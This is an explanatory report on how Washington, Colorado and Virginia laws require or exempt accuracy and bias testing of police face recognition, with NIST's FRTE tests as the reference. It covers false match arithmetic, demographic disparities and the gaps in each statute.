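# State and city laws that require accuracy and bias testing of face recognition

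## What NIST measures and why lawmakers turned to it

Face recognition software compares images of faces and estimates whether they show the same person. Since 2020, several US states have let police and other public agencies use it only if someone has tested it for accuracy and bias, or is at least free to do so. Washington requires vendors to open their systems to independent testers, Colorado exempts vendors from this requirement if they take part in federal tests, and Virginia requires 98 percent accuracy.

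Laws that require face recognition testing could rely on an existing tester, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory in the US Department of Commerce. NIST runs a continuing public test of face recognition algorithms, the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), which Patrick Grother directs. Most of the statutes still use the name it had until 2023, the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT). The test is free and open to developers from any country. According to *Patrick Grother*, a profile by the conference organiser Terrapinn, the results help developers, users and policy makers choose algorithms and write purchasing specifications. The trade publication Biometric Update reported in 2024, in *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms*, that many public and private contracts expect or require a NIST evaluation.

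### Comparisons, searches and thresholds

Face recognition software does two jobs. In verification, or 1:1 comparison, it checks whether two photos show the same person, as when a border gate compares a traveller's face with a passport photo. In identification, or 1:N search, it searches a database of known faces (the gallery) for the unknown person in a photo (the probe image), as when a detective runs a frame from a shop camera against a few million mugshots.

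Both jobs usually work the same way. A neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, and a second piece of code compares two lists and produces a similarity score. The score is not a probability. In the training slides *NIST Symposium*, Grother, Ngan and Watson stress that no standard governs the scale, with one vendor's scores running from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 100. A "90 percent match" therefore has meaning only within the product that produced it.

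The system's owner picks a threshold and treats every score at or above it as a match. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly reports as matches. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between photos of the same person that score below the threshold, so the system misses the match. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR but raises the FNMR, and a system could reach an FMR of zero by never reporting a match, which would make it useless.

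*Face Recognition: A Solved Problem?* (Grother, 2026), the slides from a June talk, illustrates the trade-off with a search in the style of Clearview AI, a face recognition company. The top three candidates in the gallery score 43.1, 42.8 and 16.26. With the same software and photos, the investigator gets no leads if the threshold is 45 and two if it is 42. If those two leads are different people, at least one is the wrong person. An accuracy figure is therefore incomplete without its threshold or the corresponding false match rate.

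### How an evaluation runs

*Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) describes NIST's testing procedure. A company or university signs an agreement and sends NIST a compiled software library, which NIST can run but does not inspect internally. NIST first checks that the library gives the same outputs on its computers as on the developer's. Then it times the software, runs the full evaluation and publishes a report. The software may not contact any server. If NIST detects an attempt, it stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes its reports.

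Developers never see the test photos, and NIST gives them no training images. They may submit at most once every four months. The limit saves computing time and is also meant to stop developers from tuning an algorithm to the hidden photos by watching its scores change, as they could with weekly submissions. NIST reissues the whole comparison whenever a new algorithm finishes testing. The March 2026 update added algorithms from two first-time developers and half a dozen returning ones, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

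NIST publishes a table of error rates, processing times and memory use. It sets no pass mark, so a legislature that wants one has to set its own. Grother states in his slides that the benchmarks are not a certification.

NIST runs algorithms on stored images, which Grother, Ngan and Watson class as technology testing. These tests are cheap, repeatable and the same for every developer, and they scale to millions of photos. They cannot measure how often a camera rejects a face or what a human reviewer does with the result. An operational test, with the real cameras and staff, can measure both, but it requires fitting measuring equipment to a working system, and the testers may still never find out which of the people passing through were impostors.

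NIST also does not test the finished products that agencies buy, which may contain older algorithms. Grother and colleagues found that in the 1:1 test, with the FMR held at one in a million, algorithms from the Denver company Rank One Computing missed 28 percent of true matches in 2017 and less than 0.2 percent in 2023. A police department that signed its contract early and never upgraded may be using an algorithm with a miss rate much closer to the 2017 figure. Grother identifies the use of such legacy algorithms as a separate risk, and a vendor's current position in NIST's table does not reduce that risk.

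### The 2019 demographic study

Average error rates can hide large differences between groups of people. In the late 2010s, much of the public argument about this relied on two studies of software that guesses a person's sex from a photo, which is a different task from recognising someone. The software had performed poorly on Black women. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) set out to measure such differences in face recognition itself. Their report, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, was published that December and listed policy makers among its intended readers.

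NIST ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The photos came from four government collections: US mugshots, portraits of applicants for immigration benefits, visa photos, and photos of travellers taken at the border. All but the border photos were of good quality. Every photo came with the person's age and sex, but only the mugshots came with race. For the rest, NIST used country of birth instead, restricted to 24 countries that had seen relatively little long-distance immigration.

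Grother's team applied one fixed threshold to everybody, as real systems almost always do, and reported both types of error for each group. Many academic studies did not use a fixed threshold. If a researcher resets the threshold for each group to give them all the same false match rate, the results cannot show differences in false matches.

The main result was that false positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually varied by less than a factor of 3. With the good-quality immigration portraits, false positives were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. With US mugshots, they were highest for American Indians. Women had more false positives than men, and the old and the very young had more than the middle-aged.

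The differences between algorithms were just as important, though people who cite the study often omit them. Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false positive rates on East Asian faces. Some search algorithms showed no detectable difference in false positives between demographic groups, and NIST noted in its announcement that the most equitable search algorithms were also among the most accurate. Grother thought more diverse training photos might explain the Asian developers' results, but the study did not investigate causes.

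Grother and colleagues therefore advised system owners to "know their algorithm", ideally by testing it on their own images, perhaps with help from a testing laboratory. This is more demanding than looking up a vendor in a public table. The study gave legislators a reason to require tests, but also a reason to doubt that NIST's tests would be enough.

### Where the differences stand now

The study's successor is *FRTE Demographics*, a table that NIST continues to update. For each 1:1 algorithm, NIST finds the threshold that gives an overall FMR of 0.00003, or about 1 false match in 33,000 comparisons. At that threshold, it computes the FMR separately for groups defined by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. Each comparison uses high-quality portraits of two different people from the same group. The table gives the lowest and highest group rates and the ratio of the two.

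Grother's June 2026 slides show what this looks like for one algorithm, number 011 from the company Innovatrics, submitted in March 2023. With the threshold set for the usual 0.00003, the false match rate was:

| Group | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | about 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | about 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | about 1 in 72 |

The last rate is about 220 times the first. Even the rate for Polish men is about twice the overall rate, presumably because the overall rate includes pairs who differ in sex, age or origin and rarely look alike. These rates come from a single 2023 algorithm, but Grother reports that the FMR of most submitted algorithms depends on demographics. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports the same pattern in the September 2026 results, although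 the leading algorithms had changed.

False negatives are a smaller problem than false matches. For one competitive US algorithm, the false non-match rate (FNMR) ranged from 0.0016 to 0.0054 depending on country of birth, according to slides by Grother, Ngan and Watson. Bad photography causes much of this gap, for example when a camera underexposes dark skin or sits too low for a tall person, and a better camera can fix it. False matches are harder to fix because, as NIST explains, they occur even when the photos are excellent.

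### From one comparison to a search

A rate of 1 in 33,000 sounds safe. In a search, though, the software may make thousands of comparisons, and each is another chance of error. Suppose that a search consists of N independent comparisons and that the person in the probe image is not in the gallery. One comparison avoids a false match with probability 1 − FMR. All N avoid it with probability (1 − FMR)^N. The chance of at least one false match is therefore

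1 − (1 − FMR)^N

With a gallery of 10,000 people and an FMR of 0.00003, the chance of at least one false match is about 26 percent. For a hypothetical group whose FMR is ten times higher, 0.0003, it is about 95 percent. In a gallery of 100, the chances are only about 0.3 and 3 percent, so the same tenfold difference in FMR produces few errors for either group.

The example assumes that the same FMR applies to everyone in the gallery. In practice, people are mostly mistaken for others of their own group, so the make-up of the gallery matters too. Grother describes a gallery with 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The FMR is 1 in 100,000 within the first group, 1 in 10 million within the second, and zero between them. If 1,000 people from each group walk past, and none is in the gallery, the system produces about 200 false matches in the smaller group and 8 in the larger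 one. To predict its own false matches, an agency therefore needs to know whom it searches for and who is in its database, and it can't get this information from NIST.

NIST also warns that the formula does not fit every search algorithm. Some do not carry out a search as N separate comparisons, and for some, Grother adds, the chance of a false match stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. The 1:1 table does not show the demographic effects of such algorithms, so they need separate search tests. NIST runs these tests and publishes a demographics leaderboard for search. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* explains the measures it uses. The gaps between groups can be as wide in search as in 1:1 comparison. One search algorithm in Grother's slides produced a false match about 1 time in 16 for East Asian women and about 1 time in 1,300 for Eastern European men.

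Many police searches use no threshold. The software returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, whether or not the right person is in the gallery. Grother and colleagues point out that every such search for an absent person yields false candidates, so differences between groups in the algorithm's false positive rate no longer matter. The outcome then depends on the person who reviews the list, and the evidence on how well people match unfamiliar faces is poor. NIST's study did not cover this review.

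In June 2026, Grother said that face recognition is a solved problem under certain conditions. A search will succeed 100 percent of the time, he said, if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the database, the database photo is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and the image has only limited quality problems. Twins, covered faces, deliberate attacks and demographic differences remain as caveats. These conditions are reasonable for a passport gate, but a crime-scene photo may not meet several of them. A poor photo lowers the chance of finding the right person, and Grother shows that very small images and faces turned away from the camera also increase false matches.

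The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes the case of Christopher Gatlin in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Police arrested him after a face recognition search with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, and he spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit. FAS counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States by March 2026. NIST's test photos are not all studio portraits, since its search test includes webcam pictures from the southern border. But those pictures show cooperative travellers facing the camera, so they still differ from footage taken by a camera above a shop door.

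### A laboratory with no power to regulate

NIST describes itself as non-regulatory. It cannot order a vendor to submit software or forbid an agency to use a bad algorithm. Any legal force its numbers have comes from the states that cite them, but those states do not control the programme. In 2023 NIST split the FRVT into FRTE, for recognising people, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation, for tasks such as estimating age. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a programme page last revised in April 2025, confirms that the submission rules stayed the same, including the four-month limit, so the statutes' use of the old name has probably done little harm.

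A more practical worry is that NIST could interrupt its testing or stop publishing the results. In August 2025 it paused its face and iris tests for a system upgrade, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*. In March 2026 the nominee for NIST director did not clearly commit to keeping the results public. NIST has continued to publish them since then, most recently in its September update.

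In its newest change to the search test, NIST decided in October 2026 that newcomers must first reach a minimum accuracy in 1:1 verification, according to *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026). Reaching that minimum certifies nothing about a product in use, but the requirement changes what participation means. Previously, a developer could enter a weak algorithm, score badly, and still truthfully claim to have taken part.

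## Washington's duty to open systems to independent testers, and Colorado's exemption

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6280* (2020), or SB 6280, is the earliest of the three laws. It requires agencies to make their vendors open face recognition systems to outside testers, and it does not use NIST's programme. The bill passed the Senate by 27 votes to 21 and the House by 53 to 43. Governor Jay Inslee signed most of it in March 2020, and it took effect on 1 July 2021 as chapter 43.386 of the state code. In 2022 Colorado copied Washington's testing duties almost word for word, but exempted any vendor that takes part in NIST's tests.

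SB 6280 applies to state and local agencies that use face recognition to identify, verify or track people. It exempts the Department of Licensing, systems that federal rules require, and identity checks that an agency runs with a federal partner at airports and seaports.

### The accountability report and the one percent clause

An agency first files a notice of intent with its "legislative authority" (the city council for a city police department, the Technology Services Board for a state agency). It then writes an accountability report, takes public comments, holds at least three community meetings and publishes the final report at least 90 days before using the system. It must update the report every two years. The council receives the report, but SB 6280 doesn't give the council a vote on it.

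The report must describe the agency's testing procedures, give information on the system's rate of false matches, and explain how the agency "will address error rates, determined independently, greater than one percent". One percent is the only accuracy figure in the act, and an agency whose system exceeds it may still go ahead after explaining how it will address the errors.

The clause does not specify which error rate it means. One percent would be a very lax standard for the false match rate (FMR) in single comparisons. It is more than 300 times the FMR at which NIST compares algorithms, and by the formula given earlier, 63 percent of searches for someone absent from a gallery of 100 people would produce a false match. If the clause means that one percent of such searches produce a false match, the standard would be strict. With a gallery of 10,000, the FMR would have to be about one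 in a million, which is 10,000 times lower than one percent.

It is also unclear whether an overall rate is enough. In Grother's slides, the Innovatrics algorithm's rate was far below one percent overall but above one percent for Nigerian women over 65. An agency that reported only the overall rate could have nothing to address.

A system already under contract when the act took effect needs no report until the agency renews or extends the contract. The act exempts such systems only from its section on notices and reports, so the duty to obtain access for testers still applies. The Security Industry Association's *Washington Facial Recognition Law FAQ* (2020), a guide by the vendors' trade group, overstates the exemption by describing these systems as free of all the law's mandates.

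### The operational test

An agency must test a face recognition system in operational conditions before using it to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The act lists criminal justice, housing, employment and health care among the areas where decisions have such effects. NIST's laboratory cannot do this testing for the agency.

SB 6280 lets the agency decide what the test involves. It sets no measure, sample size or pass mark, and it does not require anyone to publish the result. The agency must follow "all guidance provided by the developer", which makes the developer the main authority on how to use its own product well.

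The better reading of the act is that a search contributing to an arrest requires an operational test, though this isn't explicit in the text. Police could argue that they don't need the test because the software decides nothing. Departments usually describe a search result as a lead and say that a detective makes every decision. But the act separately requires trained people to review decisions of this kind and gives them the power to change the outcome. If human involvement were enough to take a decision outside the testing rule, the review requirement would apply to almost nothing.

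### Access for testers and the 90-day plan

An agency that deploys face recognition must also require its vendor to provide an "application programming interface or other technical capability, chosen by the provider". An application programming interface (API) lets outside software send images to the system and receive its results. This access is meant to allow "legitimate, independent, and reasonable tests" of accuracy and of unfair differences between groups defined by characteristics such as race, skin tone, gender, age or disability.

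A university team, for example, could send the system thousands of pairs of photos and calculate error rates from the answers. This would test the product on sale, which NIST does not do. However, the vendor chooses the interface, and the act does not require the vendor to return similarity scores or let testers change the threshold. Without either, the team can measure errors only at the threshold the vendor has set.

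The team would also need many photos. One photo each of 100 people from one group makes 4,950 pairs. At an FMR of 0.00003, the team should expect about 0.15 false matches, so it would probably see none. With 1,000 people there are 499,500 pairs and about 15 expected false matches, just enough for a rough estimate. The team would need a similar collection for every group it wanted to compare, with reliable information on each person's race, age and sex, and SB 6280 provides no photos or money.

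The act does not require anyone to run a test, so a vendor can comply indefinitely by offering an interface that no tester ever uses. *Facial Recognition* (2023), a set of slides from Washington's privacy office, repeats the testing duties for agencies but does not specify a tester, a data set or a standard.

If a tester finds "material unfair performance differences", the vendor must, within 90 days of receiving the results, develop and implement a plan to reduce the differences. SB 6280 doesn't define "material" or "unfair", and it gives no one the authority to settle disputes over whether a difference qualifies. A tester might call it unfair if one group had ten times as many false matches as another, a gap NIST often found in 2019. The vendor could answer that in a small gallery such a gap causes few errors for anyone.

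The tester must disclose its method and data in enough detail for the vendor to reproduce the test in full, so that the vendor can fix its system. This is fair to a vendor accused of bias, but it has drawbacks. The vendor could tune its next version to the disclosed photos, which NIST prevents by keeping its images hidden. A tester working with confidential photos, such as mugshots or visa portraits, might be unable to disclose them.

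No one has to approve the plan or retest the system afterwards, and the agency may keep using it in the meantime. A vendor that had just submitted an algorithm to NIST could not have NIST check the repaired version within the 90 days, because of the four-month limit on submissions. The testing section sets no penalty for a vendor that ignores it.

### How the clause became law

The bill required independent testing across groups as early as January 2020, according to the Association of Washington Cities' *Bill establishing facial recognition regulations receives a hearing* (2020). Microsoft's representative, Irene Plenefisch, testified in support of the bill alongside its prime sponsor, Senator Nguyen, according to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020). Biometric Update's *Washington county restricts facial recognition use by sheriff, country offices* later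 called the law "Microsoft-supported". These sources don't establish that Microsoft wrote the API clause.

Some opponents told the House committee that the clause allowed testing only after agencies had begun to use a system on the public, did not address biases that affect combinations of groups, and did not specify who would approve a vendor's plan. Civil liberties groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Washington, opposed the bill as a whole.

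The industry objected to the cost. Small developers mostly build software for government programmes and do not offer it publicly, so providing an interface for outsiders would burden them more than it would burden a company already selling its service online. Opponents asked that these developers be allowed to meet the requirement by taking part in NIST's tests. Jake Parker of the Security Industry Association was among those who testified against the bill, though the House report does not attribute this request to a particular witness.

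The request had some merit because NIST has far more photos than almost any outside tester could collect. The legislature did not grant it, and SB 6280 neither requires nor rewards a NIST test.

Legislators weakened the bill considerably in its last week. The final text of 12 March 2020 omits provisions that the House passed on 6 March. Those provisions let injured people sue agencies for an injunction and recover their legal costs, and required elected bodies to adopt each accountability report in a public meeting. They also required agencies to suspend existing systems until they complied, and imposed testing duties on private companies.

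Inslee then vetoed the section creating a task force to study the accuracy of face recognition across different groups and report by September 2021. This was the only study of accuracy that the act itself would have started. He called the task force's purpose "very important" but said that the budget had not funded it, and suggested that a university policy centre prepare an assessment first.

The testing clause has changed little, if at all, since then. The Washington State Legislature's codified version, *RCW 43.386.050* (2020), listed no amendments as of February 2025.

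### Washington's thin public record

No Washington agency is known to have filed an accountability report under the act. State agencies must file these reports with the Technology Services Board, and WaTech, the state's technology agency, has a web page for publishing them, *Facial Recognition*. WaTech also filed the only known notice of intent. In *Notice of Intent to explore biometric capabilities to benefit Washington residents*, Kehoe (2023), who directed the agency, announced that a new login system for state services might include optional face recognition and promised to follow chapter 43.386 if the agency went ahead. The notice cites no test results.

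There is also no known independent test under the API clause, and no known 90-day plan. This is weaker evidence of inactivity than the missing reports, because the act does not require anyone to publish tests or plans.

The exemptions explain part of the gap. The Washington State Department of Licensing's *Facial recognition* describes a system that checks whether each applicant already holds a licence under another identity. The system affects ordinary residents across the state, but SB 6280 does not require a report on it.

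Seattle's airport uses face recognition with a federal partner, US Customs and Border Protection, so the exemption for travellers' identity checks probably covers much of that use. In *How do I know that facial recognition is being used properly*, the Port of Seattle nevertheless promised its own annual report, which would include any publicly available accuracy figures for specific demographic groups. The first was due in December 2021, but no such report appears to be public. The Port says the airport system is more accurate than others because it compares travellers only with passengers on their own flight. That is plausible, since a search of a gallery of 300 with a false match rate of 0.00003 per comparison has about a 0.9 percent chance of producing a false match.

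Local bans may explain more. Twelve days after SB 6280 took effect, the Port of Seattle's commissioners prohibited biometrics for policing and mass surveillance, according to the port's *Port Permanently Bans Facial Recognition, Other Biometrics for Law Enforcement* (2021). King County also restricted face recognition, though Biometric Update notes that the county sheriff's office had already said it did not use the technology. Perhaps few agencies have anything to report, but some may use face recognition without reporting it, and the act created no inspector to check.

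### Colorado's exemption for NIST participants

Colorado's SB 22-113 kept the main parts of Washington's design. *C.R.S. Section 24-18-302* has required notices of intent and accountability reports since August 2022. *C.R.S. Section 24-18-304* requires an operational test before decisions with legal effects, an API or similar access for testers, and a 90-day plan if a test finds material unfair differences.

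Its subsection (4) then waives all of this if the vendor "is a participant" in NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing, regardless of the vendor's score. The vendor doesn't have to submit the version the agency is buying or enter the test that matches the agency's use. A company that has entered only the 1:1 test could claim the exemption for a product that searches millions of mugshots. It is also unclear how long a vendor remains a participant after its last submission. NIST's new accuracy minimum applies only to newcomers to the search test, so a weak algorithm can still enter the 1:1 test.

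The exemption replaces two tests with a NIST test that measures something else. A NIST result is a reasonable substitute for some of what an outside tester would find through an API, and often a better one, but it cannot replace an operational test. Subsection (4) also removes the duty to repair, so this section would not require a participating vendor to act even if NIST found a hundredfold gap between groups in its algorithm.

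Amendment L.006, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2022), added the exemption to the original bill. Senator Chris Hansen, a sponsor of the bill, distributed the amendment at a Senate committee hearing on 23 February 2022. The minutes, the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB22-113* (2022), record that Hansen explained amendment L.001 and discussed L.005, but record no discussion of L.006. The committee adopted L.006 without objection, 73 seconds after the entry for L.005.

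The minutes do not show who asked for the amendment. The amendment resembles what opponents had requested in Washington two years earlier, and Parker testified at this hearing too. It may have been a concession to the industry, but the Security Industry Association and Clearview AI both opposed the amended bill at a House hearing in April, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB22-113* (2022) for that day.

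Colorado did keep its Task Force for the Consideration of Facial Recognition Services, with Parker as a member. By December 2023 it had met three times and heard about police use, schools and deepfakes. Its *2023 Annual Report* (2023) contains no findings or recommendations.

### How Colorado police use the exemption

Colorado has the public reports that Washington lacks. CPR News (2024) reported that by July 2024, six agencies, most of them very small, had full authority to use face recognition in investigations. The police in Denver and Colorado Springs were not using it.

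One of the six was in Brighton, where the police department planned to use an algorithm from Rank One Computing within Lumen, an investigation platform sold by LexisNexis. The section on testing procedures in the department's *Facial Recognition Accountability Report* (2024) only lists NIST tests that Rank One had entered. The report presents this list as a requirement of subsection (4), which is a misreading because the subsection is an exemption. The report describes no operational test in Brighton.

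The report gives good figures. Rank One's algorithm ranked eighth of 388 on frontal mugshots, a result the report takes from the company's website. The worst false match rate for any demographic group was 0.01871 percent, or about 1 in 5,300, for West African women aged 65 to 99. But Brighton's detectives will search with photos of unknown suspects, and the report lists blur, low light and camera height among the factors that affect image quality. Lumen also returns several candidates, ranked by score, and a detective chooses among them, so a false match rate from 1:1 comparisons does not show how often the detective will choose the wrong person.

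The nearby Mead Police Department (2023) adopted its face recognition policy as its accountability report, separating rules from evidence even less than Brighton did. Mead used the same platform as Brighton but listed version 2.21 of Rank One's software rather than 2.4. The difference has no legal effect under Colorado's exemption, which depends on whether the company takes part in testing.

Aurora, a much larger city, followed in October 2025. Its council approved police use despite two votes against, one from a member who objected to Clearview AI, according to The Denver Gazette's *Aurora police allowed to use facial recognition tech, lawmakers decide* (2025). The City of Aurora's *Facial Recognition* page announced separate accountability reports for Rank One and Clearview AI and three public meetings in December. If both companies count as NIST participants, Aurora's police can use both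 systems without first testing either on their own photos.

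## Virginia's 98 percent threshold and other purchasing rules tied to NIST

Virginia went further than Washington and Colorado by setting a minimum score. Under a 2022 law, SB 741, police could use face recognition only if the algorithm had a true positive rate of at least 98 percent in a NIST test, meaning it found the correct match in at least 98 percent of the cases where one existed. The law expired on 1 July 2026, and Virginia's police appear to have made very little use of it.

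### How a score replaced a ban

A 2021 act had barred local and campus police from buying or deploying face recognition unless a statute expressly authorised it, according to a Virginia Public Access Project summary (2021). Departments already using the technology had to stop by 1 July 2021. The act was in practice a ban, but it did not cover the Virginia State Police.

SB 741, sponsored by Republican Delegate Jay Leftwich and Democratic Senator Scott Surovell, replaced the ban in April 2022. The Security Industry Association's *Virginia’s New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) calls SB 741 the strictest law in the country regulating police use of face recognition. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that Delegate Marcia Price, who did not think regulation was enough, cited the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested after software wrongly matched his driver's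 licence photo to grainy footage of a shoplifter.

The enacted text, LegiScan's *VA SB741* (2022), gave the state's Division of Purchases and Supply the job of deciding which technology police could use. It set four conditions:

- NIST had evaluated the technology in its Face Recognition Vendor Test.
- The algorithm had shown "at least 98 percent true positives" on one or more NIST datasets relevant to the application.
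- It had also shown "minimal performance variations" across race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender.
- The vendor supplied NIST results every year to confirm that it still complied.

A vendor therefore could not qualify merely by taking part, as it can in Colorado. The algorithm itself had to pass.

The act also limited what police could do with a result. They could not cite a match in an affidavit to establish probable cause for a warrant, though a defendant could use one as evidence of innocence. They could not track an identified person through public places in real time. The State Police's model policy had to include a procedure for a second examiner to confirm initial findings. These limits gave innocent people whom the software picks out protection that the 98 percent rule mostly does not.

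### What the purchasing division required

The Virginia Department of General Services' *Approved Facial Recognition Algorithms* (2025), a directive to police chiefs, sheriffs and campus police, explains how the division applied the law. Every approved algorithm had reached 98 percent true positives on at least five datasets in NIST's 1:1 test or three in its 1:N test. The act required that rate on only one dataset.

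The directive lists approved algorithms by version, such as clearviewai-001 and idemia-010. A department that wanted to use an unlisted algorithm could ask the division to review it, unless state technology policy barred the vendor from contracts. The directive also warns that fair outcomes depend on trained examiners and sound investigation as well as on the algorithm.

Virginia's rule doesn't specify which datasets count, even though an algorithm's score depends heavily on the photos. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, reported search results for six kinds of image, including frontal mugshots, webcam pictures and photos from traveller kiosks. With good portraits, the best algorithms failed to rank the right person first in only about 0.1 percent of searches, even in a gallery of 12 million people. Virginia's rule allows misses in 2 percent, about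 20 times as many. With the kiosk photos, in which people often look down at a screen, even the more accurate algorithms often missed in more than 20 percent of searches.

An algorithm could therefore qualify on three easier datasets and still do badly on the hardest. The act required a relevant dataset, but it is hard to say which one is relevant to a frame from a shop's security camera. The 2021 search test did not cover recognizing people in video, which NIST had evaluated separately.

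### What 98 percent means in a search

If police run 1,000 searches, each for a person in the gallery, an algorithm that meets the 98 percent rule may fail in at most 20 of them.

The directive's list uses the label "R=1, T=0" to define a successful search. In NIST's notation, a search succeeds if the right person is among the top R candidates examined and has a score of at least T, the threshold. Under the directive's label, the right person must rank first but can have any score.

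A search without a threshold returns candidates even when the person isn't in the gallery. Grother and colleagues label a threshold of zero (T=0) as the setting for investigations and report a 100 percent false positive rate for searches that return a fixed number of candidates.

The 1:N route to approval therefore says nothing about false positives. The rate is the same for every algorithm, good or bad, so it can't help the division choose between them. How often the top candidate is the wrong person depends mainly on how many of the people police search for are in the gallery. For an algorithm that scores exactly 98 percent, 1,000 searches would give these results:

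| People in the gallery | People not in the gallery | Right person ranked first | Wrong person ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 980 | 20 |
| 800 | 200 | 784 | 216 |
| 500 | 500 | 490 | 510 |
| 200 | 800 | 196 | 804 |

If half the people are absent from the database, more than half of the top candidates are wrong, even though the algorithm meets the rule. A perfect algorithm would only reduce the number of wrong top candidates from 510 to 500. A detective investigating a theft usually can't know whether the thief has ever had a mugshot taken, or therefore which row of the table applies.

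The setting is still a reasonable choice for measuring how useful a search is to investigators. Grother and colleagues suggest measuring misses among about the top 50 candidates for investigations, and Virginia's requirement that the correct match rank first is stricter. But the 1:N rule limits only misses, which mostly harm the investigation, and not false positives, which can harm someone who had nothing to do with the crime.

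The R=1, T=0 measure also counts a search as a full success whenever the right person ranks first, however weak the score. NIST (2019) warned in an earlier edition of the search report that, for at least 5 percent of images, the right person often ranks first with a score too weak to separate true matches from false ones. A human examiner then has to decide.

A 98 percent accuracy requirement would have been far harder to meet with a limit on false positives. In the 2021 tests on 12 million mugshots, NIST also calculated results with false positives limited to one in 1,000 searches for people who were not in the gallery. Under that limit, the two best algorithms missed 3 to 5 percent of the people who were in the gallery, and the other leading algorithms missed more than 8 percent, so none would have met a 98 percent requirement. Algorithms have improved since then, but a 98 percent requirement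 is still incomplete without a limit on false positives.

### How the 1:1 route differs

NIST's 1:1 test holds the false match rate (FMR) fixed, at one in a million for the Rank One results described earlier. A score of 98 percent at that setting shows that the algorithm matches most pairs of photos of the same person and rarely matches photos of different people, so this route accounts for false matches. However, the directive doesn't specify the FMR, and an algorithm could qualify by either route.

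The protection also weakens when police run a search. If they use no threshold, the FMR measured at NIST's threshold no longer limits false matches. Even with that threshold, searches of a large gallery still produce many false matches. By the formula given earlier, if the FMR is one in a million and the gallery holds one million people, about 63 percent of searches for someone not in the gallery would return at least one false match.

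The division's use of 1:1 results also raises a legal difficulty. SB 741 defined face recognition as a comparison of faces "for the purpose of identification" and required test data relevant to the application. A 1:1 test is arguably not relevant to a search through a mugshot database. Using 1:1 results let the division consider algorithms that lacked the necessary search scores, but it meant approving them for searches based on a test of a different task.

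### No number for "minimal" variation

The directive repeats the act's phrase "minimal performance variations" and states that algorithms must meet the criteria for both accuracy and demographic variation, but it sets a number only for accuracy. It also doesn't specify which error rate should vary little across demographic groups.

Whether an algorithm passes could depend on which error rate the division considers. For the competitive US algorithm mentioned earlier, the miss rates in 1:1 comparison correspond to true positive rates of 99.46 to 99.84 percent, depending on country of birth. Most people would call that variation minimal. False match rates usually vary much more, by a factor of about 220 for the Innovatrics algorithm. Most good algorithms would pass easily if the division considered only misses, but a strict rule on false matches might exclude many of them.

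The heading of the approved list refers to the false non-match rate, which suggests that the division focused on misses. The directive does not explain how the division checked for differences between groups.

The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), state training material for prosecutors and police, wrongly describes SB 741 as requiring 98 percent true positives "across all demographic groups". Such a rule would have been clearer than "minimal", since it would have set a floor for every group, but it would still have ignored false positives.

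### Which version passed

The directive told police to confirm with the vendor that its algorithm was the same one that had met the accuracy standard. This check is necessary because one version of a developer's algorithm could miss ten times as many people as another, according to Grother and colleagues. They also describe the algorithms they tested as prototypes from the developers' research laboratories, so a matching company name is little evidence that the product on sale is the one that was tested.

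Automatic updates could make it hard to check whether the State Police was using an approved algorithm. Its system came from DataWorks Plus, a South Carolina vendor, and used algorithms from Rank One Computing. According to the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025), the algorithms updated automatically during routine maintenance. An update could make the software more accurate, but it could also replace an approved version with an unapproved one without anyone at the agency choosing to.

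The algorithm's name also changes between the State Police's reports. The 2022 report called it RankOne-014. The 2023 and 2024 reports both listed product version 2.4.4, but the 2023 report named the algorithm "RankOne-01" and the 2024 report named it "RankOne-015". The 2023 name may be missing a digit. Either way, an outsider would need the vendor's help to match the installed product to a line in NIST's table.

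The department also reports that NIST periodically carried out the State Police's "quality assurance testing". This probably refers to Rank One's results rather than a test of the police system itself.

Yearly confirmation was also slow compared with development, because a developer could submit three new versions between confirmations even with NIST's four-month limit. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August 2026 that it ranked first in most of NIST's search scenarios. The Virginia directive had approved idemia-010 and idemia-011 more than a year earlier, and a department using either could not assume that the new results applied to the version it used.

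### Very little use to report

SB 741 required police to publish yearly figures on their searches, including the demographics of the people searched for, the algorithms used and any independent test results. The Department of Criminal Justice Services then had to analyse the figures and recommend improvements. No police department reported using face recognition in 2023 or 2024, so the agency had nothing to analyse and made no recommendations, including on the accuracy of identification across demographic groups.

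To find out why no police department had reported using face recognition, the department surveyed 199 local and campus police departments in May and June 2025 and received 154 usable responses. Three said they had used it in those two years. Two had withheld their data to protect continuing investigations, which the law allowed in some circumstances, and the third did not know it had to report. The official count of zero was therefore wrong, though the survey suggests that actual use was rare.

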